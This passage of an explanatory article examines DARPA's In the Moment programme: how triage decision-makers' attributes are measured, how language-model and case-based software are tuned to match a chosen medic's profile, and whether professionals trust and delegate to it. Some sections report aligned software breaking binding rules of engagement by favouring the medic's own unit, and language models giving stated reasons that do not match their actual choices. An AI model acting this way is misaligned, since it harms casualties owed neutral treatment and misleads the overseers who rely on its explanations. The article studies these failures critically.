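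Cohn and colleagues don't explain the squeeze in detail, but one likely cause is that a single number can't capture the spread in a person's real decisions. A person might make one kind of choice 70% of the time, a second kind 20% and a third kind 10%. If the target is "the first kind", software that always chooses the first kind gets a perfect score, and software that copies the person exactly gets a lower one.

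SoarTech therefore switched to distributions, which record how often a person gives each sort of answer. When answers are scores on a scale, the team builds the distribution by kernel density estimation. This places a small hump, usually bell-shaped, over each observed answer and adds the humps together into a smooth curve. For n answers x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at any point x is

f(x) = (1/nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

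where K is the shape of the hump and h is its width. The medic who swung between extremes gets a curve with two hills, one at each end of the scale, and the one who compromised gets a single hill near the middle.

The researcher has to choose the width of the humps. Narrow humps produce a spike at each observed answer, as if the medic could never give any other, and wide humps merge the two hills into one. With a dozen answers, the choice of width can change the curve about as much as the answers do.

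This is a distribution of one person's decisions. For a group target, the distribution instead shows how common each attribute is across the pool.

### The alignment score

To compare a person's distribution with the software's, SoarTech uses Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no overlap at all. The calculation first averages the two distributions, then measures how far each one is from that average. If the person makes choice i with probability pᵢ and the software with probability qᵢ, and mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, then

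JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

If the person makes three kinds of choice 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the software makes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the averages are 60%, 25% and 15%. The first term in the person's half of the formula is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6), or about 0.156. Adding the terms for the other two choices (−0.064 and −0.058) gives about 0.033. The same sum for the software is about 0.030. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, roughly 0.03.

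Cohn and colleagues don't give the formula that converts a divergence into a score, so the last column below uses 1 minus the divergence.

| Software's pattern (%) | Divergence from 70/20/10 | 1 − divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (random choice) | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Software with nearly the opposite priorities still scores 0.63, which sounds like a respectable partial match. The lowest possible score is 0.24, because this person makes every kind of choice at least sometimes. Software that picks at random scores 0.89, so a score of 0.85 would be worse than random choice, even though most readers would take it for a strong result. Alignment scores would be easier to interpret if they were published with comparisons, such as the scores of a random chooser, another trusted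 expert, and the same person answering a second time.

The score also compares only overall patterns, not decisions on individual cases. For example, a medic might favour the survivable casualty in the first seven of ten probes and the worst injured in the last three. Software that favours the worst injured in the first three and the survivable casualty in the last seven has the same 70/30 pattern, so its divergence is zero. Yet the two disagree on six of the ten cases, including the last three, where the medic may have had good reasons for switching to the worst injured.

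Another weakness of the divergence is that it doesn't measure how far apart two answers are. If two medics' answers form narrow hills at 0.7 and 0.8 that don't overlap, the divergence is as large as for hills at 0.1 and 0.9. Other measures handle this better, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Hu and colleagues rejected it because their answers had no natural order, but SoarTech's scores do, so that objection wouldn't apply to them.

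### How many answers a profile needs

SoarTech estimated from early analyses that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. Answering that many would take a working surgeon a long time, and the team used fewer. The trial with 32 medical staff used about 12 probes per attribute, which Cohn and colleagues judged too few for a detailed distribution. The next study used only six per scenario and a new method of building distributions from small samples.

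A medic might favour the survivable casualty 70% of the time in the long run. In 12 probes, there is about a 95% chance that this medic would do so between 6 and 11 times, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 50% to 92%. With 40 probes, the likely range narrows to between 23 and 33 times, or about 58% to 83%, which is still imprecise.

Chance also raises the measured divergence. If a medic and a perfect copy each answer 12 probes, and both have a true tendency of 70/20/10, the divergence between their observed patterns will average roughly 0.06, about twice the true divergence of the 50/30/20 software in the table. Kernel density estimation reduces this noise by smoothing the curves, but it also blurs real differences and can't supply information about decisions the medic never made.

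This problem affects a group profile in two ways, because each member's profile is uncertain and the group has only three to five members. With two attributes, five people are five points on a plane. If the software's profile falls near two of them, the amount of smoothing the researcher applies mostly determines whether the software counts as being in a well-populated area.

### Whether attributes are stable

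These measurements are useful only if a person who favours saving the most lives when answering the probes still does so in the field a year later. Cohn and colleagues start from the principle that attributes are stable traits. They give the example of a medic who begins with the casualties most likely to survive and moves on to more critical ones once enough people are safe. On their reading, the medic's priorities stay the same as the circumstances change.

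That may well be right in this example, but it is an assumption, and a researcher could explain away almost any inconsistency the same way. A proper test would measure the same people twice, some weeks apart and with different scenarios, and check whether each person's two profiles resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. Cohn and colleagues list how profiles change over time as a topic for future work. In its 2025 call to small businesses, DARPA was more cautious and asked for models that allow for varying degrees of consistency within a person as well as between people.

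The question is harder to settle because the list of attributes changed between studies. SoarTech's foundation study, its metrics trial and its later studies used three different sets, and only quality of life appeared in more than one. If researchers found that people's quality-of-life scores stayed steady for a year, they would learn little about risk aversion.

### Inferring a profile from other people's answers

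SoarTech changed how it measures attributes after its third study, in which results for quality of life were weak and inconsistent. In the earlier method, experts assigned a fixed score to each answer, which risked mistakes like the one in the invented probe above. The newer, calibration-based method derives the meaning of an answer from how a larger population behaves.

Members of this population first answer simplified probes with a plain trade-off, and their answers show each person's value on an attribute. They then answer the realistic probes, so the researchers can work out how likely a person with a given attribute value is to choose each option in each probe. When a new medic answers the same realistic probes, the researchers look for the attribute value that fits the medic's answers.

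Cohn and colleagues don't give the calculation, but a simple version might work like this. Suppose that, on one probe, 80% of people with a high volume-of-life score treat the survivable casualty first, compared with 30% of people with a low score. On another probe, the figures are 60% and 50%. A new medic treats the survivable casualty first on both probes. If high and low scores were equally likely beforehand, the first answer raises the probability that this medic belongs in the high group from 50% to 73%. The second raises it only to 76%, because the two groups behave almost alike on that probe.

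This is an improvement because a probe that everyone answers the same way now counts for nothing, whatever an expert thought it measured. A few answers also reveal more about a person, since the researchers already know from other people what each answer tends to mean. Cohn and colleagues recalculated the third study's alignment scores this way and report that the profiles were more accurate and predicted trust better, although they were rescoring the same data that had prompted the change.

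The method works only if the new medic's answers reflect the same reasons as the population's. If most of the population treats the survivable casualty first to save more lives, a medic who does so because chest wounds make them squeamish will appear to share that aim. Cohn and colleagues don't report the population's size or make-up, so it's hard to know how well it represents military medics.

The risk is greater with software. A program that always treats the first casualty on the list would still receive a volume-of-life score, because the calculation finds the best-fitting human value for any set of answers. Researchers can catch this fault by changing the order of the casualties and repeating the test. More generally, they should check whether a program's answers closely match any human pattern before reporting which one fits best.

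### BBN's labelled answers

Hu and colleagues based their published scenarios on definitions of attributes rather than on a population. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 of them, borrowing the forced-choice dilemmas long used in moral psychology. Each answer is labeled as expressing a high or low value of an attribute. The scenario's writer assigned the label and at least one other researcher reviewed it. The team wanted the connection between answer and label to be obvious to anyone who knew the attribute's definition.

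Their measure is alignment accuracy, the share of answers that match a target label. If researchers instruct software to show high fairness and it picks the high-fairness answer in five of six scenarios, its accuracy is 83%. This is easier to understand than a divergence, and random choice between two answers scores 50%, not 89%. But it measures how well software follows an instruction to be "high" or "low", and neither label accurately describes a person who favours the survivable casualty 70% of the time. It also doesn't use any surgeon's answers, so it can't show that the software resembles anyone.

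The scenarios are also unevenly divided. Utilitarianism has 21, fairness has six and protocol focus has three, so changing one answer moves the protocol focus score by 33 percentage points.

When a scenario's label is obvious, an outsider can read the scenario and dispute the label, which is much harder to do with a value that researchers inferred from a population's statistics. That is an advantage of BBN's approach for anyone who later has to approve such a system. But if the connection is obvious to researchers, it's probably obvious to participants too. A medic who would in fact treat a friend from the same unit first may not want to say so on a form, and the resulting profile would make the medic look fairer than they are.

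### Checking profiles against freer behaviour

Every measure so far compares answers to short questions with each other, but people doing real triage don't choose from a list of five options. To test whether profiles carry over to a setting with fewer constraints, ITM's researchers used people's scores on the attribute probes to predict what they would do in a virtual-reality scene.

McVay and colleagues report that the scores predicted behaviour, including the order in which participants treated casualties, evacuation decisions, tagging (marking each casualty with a priority), proximity, and what happened when the researchers introduced a threat. This is probably the most useful evidence that the attributes are more than habits of filling in questionnaires, because a medic whose answers and actions are consistent must have some trait that affects both.

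McVay and colleagues name the effects but don't give their size or the number of people in the check, so it is unclear how much the profiles predict. They also don't say how many relationships they tested, and five effects out of six would be much stronger evidence than five out of fifty. McVay leads the evaluation team, but the check is not independent of the developers, because the co-authors include researchers from BBN, Kitware and Kairos.

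Virtual reality also has limits, which probably matter most for the personal safety attribute because participants know the danger isn't real. A medic who runs towards a casualty under simulated fire might well stay behind a wall under real fire.

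## Building software that decides as a chosen person would

A developer in ITM starts with a description of a situation, a list of possible actions, and a target, which is the attribute profile of the person or group the software should resemble. The software must choose one of the actions, preferably with a reason. Kitware's team does this mostly with language models, and Parallax's team uses a store of past decisions. Neither team trains a new language model for each surgeon. Hu and colleagues used prompts because there was too little triage data to train on.

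### Prompting a model and pooling its answers

The simplest method is to describe the target in the language model's instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote "high" and "low" instructions for each of their six attributes. The instructions for low fairness, for instance, are to favour patients who have high status or belong to one's own group. The model then receives one of the 62 triage scenarios with numbered options and writes its reasoning, followed by the number of its choice.

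A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers often ask several times and take a majority vote. Hu and colleagues also asked the question under the opposite instructions. To align the software with high fairness, they collected five answers under high-fairness instructions and five under low-fairness instructions. Each high-fairness answer added a point to the option it selected, each low-fairness answer subtracted one, and the option with the highest total won.

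Suppose option 1 is the fair choice, but the model leans heavily towards option 2. Under the high instructions it picks option 1 twice and option 2 three times, and under the low instructions it picks option 2 all five times. A majority vote of the high answers would select option 2. Subtracting the low votes from the high votes gives option 1 a score of 2 and option 2 a score of −2, so option 1 wins. The subtraction cancels the model's general lean and leaves the effect of the instructions.

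Subtracting the opposite answers worked better than repetition alone. With Llama 2 13B, one answer per question matched high targets 79.6% of the time and low targets 76.1%. A majority vote of five answers made almost no difference, but using five answers for the target and five for its opposite raised the figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon 7B, a weaker model, matched high targets less often with the full method (46.5%) than without any instructions (60.6%). These scores are from 2024 and now dated, but the benefit of subtracting opposite answers is still relevant.

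Subtraction can also discard a good answer. Suppose one of three options is to stop a massive bleed, which almost anyone would do first. The model picks it four times out of five under the high instructions and five times out of five under the low ones, so its total is −1. Another option, picked once under the high instructions, has a total of 1 and wins. The dataset mostly avoids this problem because its scenarios set a high answer against a low one, but real emergencies won't always offer that contrast.

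### Rating every option

In Kitware's later method, developed by Adams and colleagues, the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. The model no longer makes the final choice; the software uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. The prompt for an attribute contains its definition, the rating scale and five examples with known scores, taken from scenarios similar to the new one. The model compares all the options at once and writes a reason before each score. The software can repeat this five times and average the scores.

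If an option's ratings are r₁, r₂ and so on, and the target values are t₁, t₂ and so on, the distance between them is

d = √((r₁ − t₁)² + (r₂ − t₂)² + …)

Suppose the attributes are continuing care and risk aversion, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Option A, finishing with the current casualty, has ratings of (0.7, 0.6). Option B, switching to a new arrival, has ratings of (0.3, 0.5). Two surgeons with different profiles get different decisions from the same ratings:

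| Surgeon's target | Distance to A | Distance to B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.8) | √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 | √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 | B |
| (0.8, 0.6) | √(0.1² + 0²) = 0.10 | √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51 | A |

The software doesn't need to run the language model again for the second surgeon. One of the datasets that Adams and colleagues used allows 117,649 different targets, and one set of ratings works for all of them, whereas prompting needs a new run for each. The first run is slower, though, because the prompts are longer and each attribute needs a separate prompt.

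The distance rule treats every decision separately, which can exaggerate a person's tendencies. Suppose a surgeon puts the worst injured first in six cases out of ten, and each case offers two options, rated 1 (worst injured first) and 0. With a target of 0.6, the software picks the option rated 1 every time, because 1 is 0.4 away from the target and 0 is 0.6 away. It never picks the option rated 0, which the surgeon picks in four cases out of ten. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues score software by how close the average value of its choices is to the target, so this software would get 0.6 out of 1. To do better, it would need information about why the surgeon sometimes doesn't put the worst injured first.

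### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and adapting what people did then. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, Rauch, Addison and colleagues describe the parts of the system that Parallax's team built. Molineaux and colleagues reported in 2024 that it improved alignment in simulated military triage. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* sets out their two-stage algorithm.

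The first stage takes place before anyone uses the system. For each scenario with a known decision, the software lists the possible decisions and analyses them. It repeatedly simulates what might follow from each one, estimates facts that the medic can't observe, and applies rules of thumb like those people use in a hurry. It stores the results as a case, with the attribute value of the person who made the decision. It also learns how much weight to give each feature when judging whether two cases are similar.

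In the second stage, the software receives a new scenario and finds the most similar stored cases for each possible decision. It then averages their attribute values, giving closer matches more weight. For example, the three nearest cases for option A might have risk tolerances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimate for A is 0.77. If the estimate for option B is 0.35 and the target is 0.7, the software picks A.

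The last step is nearly the same as in Kitware's method, but this system takes its ratings from recorded decisions, while Kitware's takes them from a language model's reading of the text. Recorded decisions are easier to challenge, because a surgeon can look at the three cases and object that one is nothing like the current patient. But the software needs enough recorded decisions, and a casualty with an unusual injury may have no close match. *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation* (2024) compares three ways of generating extra cases and applies them to two military triage datasets. Generated cases can fill gaps in a case base, but they don't provide new evidence about how surgeons decide.

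### Whether aligned versions match their targets

In ITM's own tests, the aligned systems match their targets better than baseline versions. McVay and colleagues report a significantly better match on each of the four attributes they tested singly, and on several combinations of two. The result also held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and for targets that combined all four attributes and came from the profiles of real participants. The test with real profiles is the most persuasive, because nobody designed those profiles to be easy to match. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues report that the rating method improved alignment scores in military triage by an average of 31% over the baseline.

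The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it has no information about the target. On the 62-scenario dataset it can hardly score above 50%, because a baseline that always gives the same answer to a two-option scenario is right for either the high target or the low one, but not both. In *ALIGN*, a paper on Kitware's open-source framework for comparing such systems, three of the four baseline models scored 50.0% and the fourth 48.6%. With the target in the prompt, the same models scored between 65.7% and 75.3%, so the instructions change the decisions in roughly the intended direction.

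Comparing different ways of aligning software is more informative. The best performer in *ALIGN* was Kaleido, a specialised model for judging whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Its larger version averaged 82.6% but scored only 50% on fairness. Adams and colleagues compared rating with prompting on two datasets that don't involve triage. One has chatbot replies to morally contested questions, and the other has replies that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. With a small Llama model of 3 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), rating beat prompting by 58.1% to 55.1% on the first and by 59.0% to 52.0% on the second. Random choice would get about 50%. Rating therefore seems to be the better method, but software that made the intended choice 58% of the time would be a poor match for a surgeon's decisions.

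*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project with ITM funding, breaks the decision into smaller steps. The language model tabulates the relevant facts about each option and weights each fact by its importance to the target. The procedure drops facts with low weights, adds up the rest to score each option, and has the model write an explanation. Chen and colleagues also corrected the triage dataset and expanded it to 200 scenarios. The table gives the accuracy of one model, GPT-4o, on this larger set.

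| Method | High targets (%) | Low targets (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No target | 85.5 | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| Target in the prompt | 88.0 | 22.0 | 55.0 |
| Target, with step-by-step reasoning | 87.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 |
| Majority of three answers | 89.0 | 49.5 | 69.3 |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5 | 68.0 | 79.3 |

Nearly all of DecisionFlow's gain is on low targets. The gain also varies by model, and with Llama 3.1 8B the method beat the best alternative by only 0.4 points. DecisionFlow was not compared with the best version of prompting, because the majority vote used here leaves out the answers given under opposite instructions, which had produced the improvement for Hu and colleagues.

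The health insurance study compared case-based reasoning with GPT-4 and GPT-5, which used the pooling method of Hu and colleagues. Each system chose insurance plans for three invented customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Overall accuracy was 89.2% for both case-based reasoning and GPT-4, and 89.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead of 0.3 points amounts to about nine of 3,000 decisions.

The systems differed more on individual customers. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers but weaker for the moderate one, where case-based reasoning did better. Avoiding all risk is easy to describe, but a risk tolerance of 0.5 is hard to put into words without suggesting one of the extremes. A case-based system can use the number directly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the case-based system had 5,000 training questions and the language models had none. The "correct"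 choices also depended on a neural network's estimates of the risk tolerance behind each plan. Both kinds of system can evidently recover a regular pattern, but real surgeons' choices are likely to be less regular.

### Several attributes, and which ones count

Real decisions usually involve more than one attribute, but Adams and colleagues found that prompting became less accurate as they added attributes. When the target included all five attributes in their second dataset, prompting did no better than chance. Rating stayed above chance throughout, probably because the model rates one attribute at a time.

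Rating can lead to the wrong choice when an attribute is irrelevant. Suppose a surgeon's target is 0.2 for risk aversion and 0.9 for moral desert, and nothing in the scenario bears on whether either casualty deserves help. Option A gets 0.3 on risk aversion and option B gets 0.5, so A is the better match. But the model still has to rate moral desert, and it happens to give A 0.3 and B 0.7. The distances from the target are then 0.61 for A and 0.36 for B, so the software picks B because of two meaningless ratings. A developer can prevent this by multiplying each squared difference by a weight and setting the weight to zero for irrelevant attributes.

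Someone or something then has to set the weights. Kitware has added a step to its rating method that predicts which attributes are relevant to a case. Language models may not be good at this. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that statistical methods were better than a language model at selecting the personal attributes that best predict people's survey answers, and that the model's selections were inconsistent. But statistical selection needs answers from many people, and ITM doesn't have many surgeons. In DecisionFlow too, human reviewers of 80 cases found that weighting and filtering the facts was the least accurate step, partly because it discarded too much information.

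### Large models or local ones

A medic hours from a hospital may have no connection to a data centre, so it matters how well a model small enough to run nearby performs. Adams and colleagues ran their main tests on a single graphics processor. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the rating method's accuracy from 59.0% to 68.4% on the dataset of scored replies, but only from 58.1% to 58.9% on the moral questions. In *ALIGN*, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 75.0% on triage, compared with 74.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

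Another possibility is to divide the work between a small model and a stronger one. On the triage set, DecisionFlow scored 68.4% when a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did everything and 79.3% when GPT-4o did. When the small model extracted the facts and GPT-4o did the rest, the score was 76.5%. Most of the gain in this comparison came from using a stronger model for the later steps, although Chen and colleagues emphasise the importance of extracting the facts. This is a drawback for the medic, because the later steps would need a connection.

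All of these models are now old, and current small ones may well do better, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison. A model that the military can download also has the advantage of staying the same after testing, whereas a company that provides a model over the internet can change or withdraw it.

### Biases, wrong ratings and doubtful reasons

A language model has its own tendencies before anyone gives it a target, and they can be strong. Without instructions, GPT-4o gave the "high" answer 85.5% of the time. The gap between high and low accuracy was 22 points for the smallest Qwen model that Chen and colleagues tested, 64 points for a larger one and 71 for GPT-4o. The likely cause is that companies train their models to be fair and to follow rules. This training is desirable in a public chatbot, but it makes it harder for the model to copy a surgeon who readily departs from protocol.

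A model may also adopt some of a target's priorities and not others. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests this on an organisation's loan decisions. When the models received the organisation's policy, the weight they gave to an applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, in line with the organisation's practice. The weight they gave to sex and personal status stayed at about half of the organisation's. Most people would welcome that failure, but an overall accuracy score wouldn't reveal it. Whoever is responsible for a triage system should decide which of a surgeon's priorities to leave out, rather than let a commercial model's existing tendencies determine this.

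Software that follows its target too faithfully can break a binding rule. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues illustrate their method with a medic who has two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. The baseline version cites the rules and treats the enemy first. The aligned version, with a target of 90 out of 100 for favouring one's own group, treats the soldier first because of "closer group affiliation". The soldier's internal injuries might have justified the same choice, but choosing by affiliation breaks the rule. The software did what its developers asked, but they should have checked for a binding rule before applying the attribute.

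Models also misjudge medical facts. *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making* (Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's priority tags for simulated casualties with those that three standard triage protocols would assign. Without a protocol in its instructions, the model tended to rate casualties as less severely hurt than the protocols did. Adding the protocol helped, and adding worked examples helped further. But under two of the protocols, the examples also led the model to tag more casualties as "immediate" when the correct tag was "delayed".

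In the rating method, one wrong rating can reverse a decision. In the example with the two surgeons, B's rating for risk aversion was 0.5. If the model had given it 0.25, B's distance from the first surgeon's target would have been 0.56 instead of 0.32, and the software would have chosen A. Chen and colleagues found several kinds of errors in DecisionFlow's output. In one case with a target of high continuing care, the model left out that a patient was already prepared for surgery. In another, it scored two options 1.26 and 1.17 and then chose the lower-scoring one. Kitware's method avoids that last mistake because ordinary code compares the distances.

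The reasons given for a decision need to be checked separately from the decision itself. When Hu and colleagues pool answers, the software displays the reasoning from one randomly chosen answer that favoured the winning option. That reasoning can't explain the result if the subtracted answers decided it. The reasoning can also rely on something other than the attribute in the instructions. In one published example, the target was high continuing care, and the model chose to keep a robber in the ambulance instead of switching to the shop clerk he had shot. Part of its explanation was that medics shouldn't judge whether patients deserve care, which has more to do with fairness and moral desert than with continuing care.

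Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often a model's stated reason fits its behaviour. They gave language models hundreds of choices between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. From each model's choices they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the estimate only 61% of the time. Because the weights failed to predict a fifth of the choices, some of this disagreement may come from errors in the estimates rather than from the models. Even so, a medic shouldn't take a fluent explanation as proof of how the software reached its decision.

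Kitware's rating method partly avoids this problem. The choice follows from the ratings by arithmetic, so the ratings explain the choice. But it is still unclear why the model gave each rating.

### From triage to network defence

A triage probe involves one decision, but defending a network takes hundreds in a row. In the simulation that Mujtaba and colleagues used, an attack on a network of 16 computers lasts 200 steps, and at each step the defending agent picks one of 178 actions, such as restoring a machine or removing malware. The agent learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, which falls when the attacker takes over machines or disrupts the main service, or when the agent restores a machine. The researchers left three critical servers out of the reward, so the trained agent had no incentive to protect them, even though confidentiality, integrity and availability all depend on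 them.

To steer the agent, the software scores each action by its distance from the ideal action for the chosen priority, much as in triage, and gives closer actions a higher probability. It then mixes these probabilities with those of the trained agent:

P(action) = (1 − α) × P(trained agent) + α × P(priority)

Suppose the trained agent has a 0.02 probability of restoring the database server, and the priority sets that probability at 0.40. With α at 0.5, the probability becomes 0.21. An operator can change α or the priority during an attack. In the adaptive version, the software sets α to 1 when it detects damage to a relevant server and to 0 otherwise.

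The table shows the results when the priority was confidentiality. The best possible reward is 0, and lower damage is better.

| Agent | Steps that served the priority | Reward | Damage to critical servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only watches | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained, no steering | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Steering at α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Steering at α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
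| Adaptive steering | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for the priority | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

Mujtaba and colleagues use the second column as their alignment score, which differs from the scores in triage. That column alone would favor full steering, which protects the critical servers hardly better than half steering and leaves the rest of the network worse off than an agent that does nothing would. Full steering gets a perfect score mostly because the priority has complete control.

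Retraining gave the best balance on this small network, but the agent needs retraining whenever the priority changes, and the method failed on larger networks. On a network of 46 computers with availability as the priority, only 6% of the retrained agent's steps served the priority, compared with 89% on the small network. Adaptive steering still cut the damage to the critical servers from 0.59 to 0.08, but its reward was −11,206, worse than the −8,343 for an agent that only watched. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much the commander values those servers relative to the rest of the network.

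The adaptive version also reacts late, because it changes course only after an attacker has damaged a relevant server and detects the damage one step afterwards. Restoring the server brings the service back, which helps if the priority is availability, but if the priority is confidentiality, the intruder may already have copied the data.

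## Testing whether professionals will delegate to it

Medics may refuse to hand decisions to software even if it closely matches a surgeon's profile. ITM researchers therefore show professionals a set of triage decisions, ask how much they trust whoever made them, and check whether trust rises with the alignment score.

### How the blinded test works

In DARPA's 2022 design, professionals judge each decision without knowing whether the aligned version, the baseline version or an experienced person made it. This keeps them from accepting or rejecting a decision merely because software made it. The person serves as a control. If professionals almost always chose the person over both versions, their preference for the aligned version over the baseline would matter much less.

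The programme's evaluation team later ran a study that, as McVay and colleagues describe it, went roughly like this:

1. A medic answers probes, and the researchers work out the medic's attribute profile.
2. The researchers pick two targets for the software, one close to the medic's profile and one far from it.
3. The medic reads decisions by software set to the close target (the aligned version), by software set to the distant target (a misaligned version) and by the baseline version.
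4. The medic rates their trust in each of the three.
5. The medic chooses whether to delegate to the aligned version or the baseline.

Software with a target may decide more consistently than software without one, so medics might prefer the aligned version for its consistency rather than its values. The misaligned version helps to rule this out because it should be about as consistent but has the wrong values for that medic. If medics trust the misaligned version least, they are probably responding to the values. DARPA had suggested similar checks in 2022, such as having a person follow a script of decisions that express particular attributes.

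These steps leave out the human control. They also match the software to the medic who is judging it, so a good result would not show that medics would trust software that decides like someone else, however experienced. This matters because a soldier with little medical training may not share the priorities of the experts whom the software should resemble. The design fits DARPA's field hospital example better, because the software there would match the surgeon who relies on it.

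### What DARPA counted as success

DARPA set three preliminary targets for each phase and kept the right to change them.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often professionals prefer the aligned version to the baseline | 60% | 85% |
| Correlation between alignment scores and ratings of trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Where the aligned software's attributes must fall | Within the largest cluster of experts | Within one person's attributes |

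The call's table gives the Phase 2 preference target as 85%, but its text says 80%. Kitware later used 85%.

Choosing at random would give 50%, so 60% is a low bar, but showing that software has cleared it still takes a fair amount of data. If the aligned version wins 60% of 30 independent choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. At the same win rate, it would take about 100 choices for the range to exclude 50%. The research on nurses' accuracy is also an odd basis for these percentages, because the share of questions people answer correctly has no obvious bearing on how often one version of a program should beat another.

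The preference test depends on two teams' work. If professionals don't prefer the aligned version, the measurement team may have got the profile wrong, or the software may have failed to follow a correct profile closely. That is why DARPA added the other two targets. The correlation tests the alignment score, and the check on attributes tests the software, preferably with probes it hasn't seen.

For the correlation, DARPA specified the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is stricter than the ordinary correlation, r, and normally no higher for the same data. Suppose three systems have alignment scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a medic's trust ratings, converted to the same scale, are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The ratings rise by the same amount as the scores, so r is 1. But each rating is 0.4 higher than the matching score, and one common version of the ICC, which counts that gap as disagreement,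 gives 0.33. For measures of trust, DARPA treated values from 0.25 to 0.4 as medium and values above 0.4 as strong.

### SoarTech's dry run and the study after it

SoarTech's first structured test of the link between alignment and trust was its dry run with 32 medical staff. They worked through text and virtual-reality scenarios about volume of life and quality of life. Another team supplied decisions from two kinds of software, one built on a language model and the other on past cases, tuned to between 14 and 16 different targets. Cohn and colleagues report that participants saw only the decisions, with no scores or explanations, and didn't know whether a person or a program had made them. After each block of scenarios, participants rated how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how willing they were to delegate similar decisions to it.

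The alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. (A result is usually called "significant" if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when no link exists.) Cohn and colleagues blame too few probes, unclear scenarios, and software trained on too narrow a range of situations.

Those explanations are reasonable, because noise makes weak correlations harder to detect. If half of the variation in the measured alignment scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.21. A study with one rating from each of 32 people would detect it less than a quarter of the time. SoarTech collected several ratings per person, which improves the odds, but it could still easily have missed a real correlation. The dry run results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that alignment has little effect on trust.

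For the next study, SoarTech kept the two attributes but used fewer probes, added injury severity scores and changed how it built its distributions. Participants also saw the options the software had not chosen, so they could see the trade-off in each decision. The tuned software's behavior now differed more from the baseline's, and the alignment scores were more spread out.

This time, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life. For quality of life, the results were still weak or inconsistent. So many things changed at once that it is hard to know which produced the improvement. If the severity scores did, the link might weaken again in the field.

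SoarTech then rescored the attributes with its calibration-based method, and alignment now predicted trust and delegation for both. Cohn and colleagues conclude that alignment "meaningfully affects" trust and willingness to delegate.

That conclusion is premature for quality of life, because SoarTech rescored the same data on which its first method had failed. If no link existed and researchers tried five unrelated scoring methods, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The risk here is probably smaller, because Cohn and colleagues report only one new method, and two ways of scoring the same answers are related.

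The risk of bias in experts' fixed scores is also a good reason for the change, regardless of the results, and the researchers left the rest of the analysis as it was. That justifies using the new method from now on. To show that it works, they would have to settle the scoring beforehand and apply it to new participants.

Kitware describes Phase 1 more confidently. It reports that aligned software received higher trust ratings and made people more willing to delegate, but it gives no percentage to compare with the 60% target.

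### The study of 64 military medical staff

The evaluation team's later study has the strongest results so far. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii: 52 combat medics, seven emergency medical technicians, six nurses, six physician assistants, three paramedics and one person whose role was unspecified. The results cover up to 64 of them. None was listed as a doctor, so the study provides little evidence about whether a senior surgeon would delegate.

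Trust in the software rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the software's target had a single attribute (189 ratings by 63 people) and 0.23 when it combined several (256 ratings by 64 people). When forced to choose between an aligned version and the baseline, participants picked the aligned version 85% of the time, and they were more likely to prefer it the closer the alignment was (odds ratio 2.75).

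The preference rate matches the Phase 2 target, but the correlation falls short of the Phase 1 target. McVay and colleagues report r, and DARPA's measure, the ICC, is normally no higher, so the gap would probably be at least as wide on that measure. The study also deliberately included a close match and a poor match for each medic. Such extremes tend to raise a correlation, so this one is low for the study's design, and it could be lower still among systems that differ only slightly.

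McVay and colleagues' slides are undated, but the agenda of a US military medical symposium, MHSRS's *Breakout Sessions* (2026), lists the talk for 5 August 2026. The research may be much older, because the slides list cyber defence as a possible future direction, although it was already part of Phase 2, which began in April 2025.

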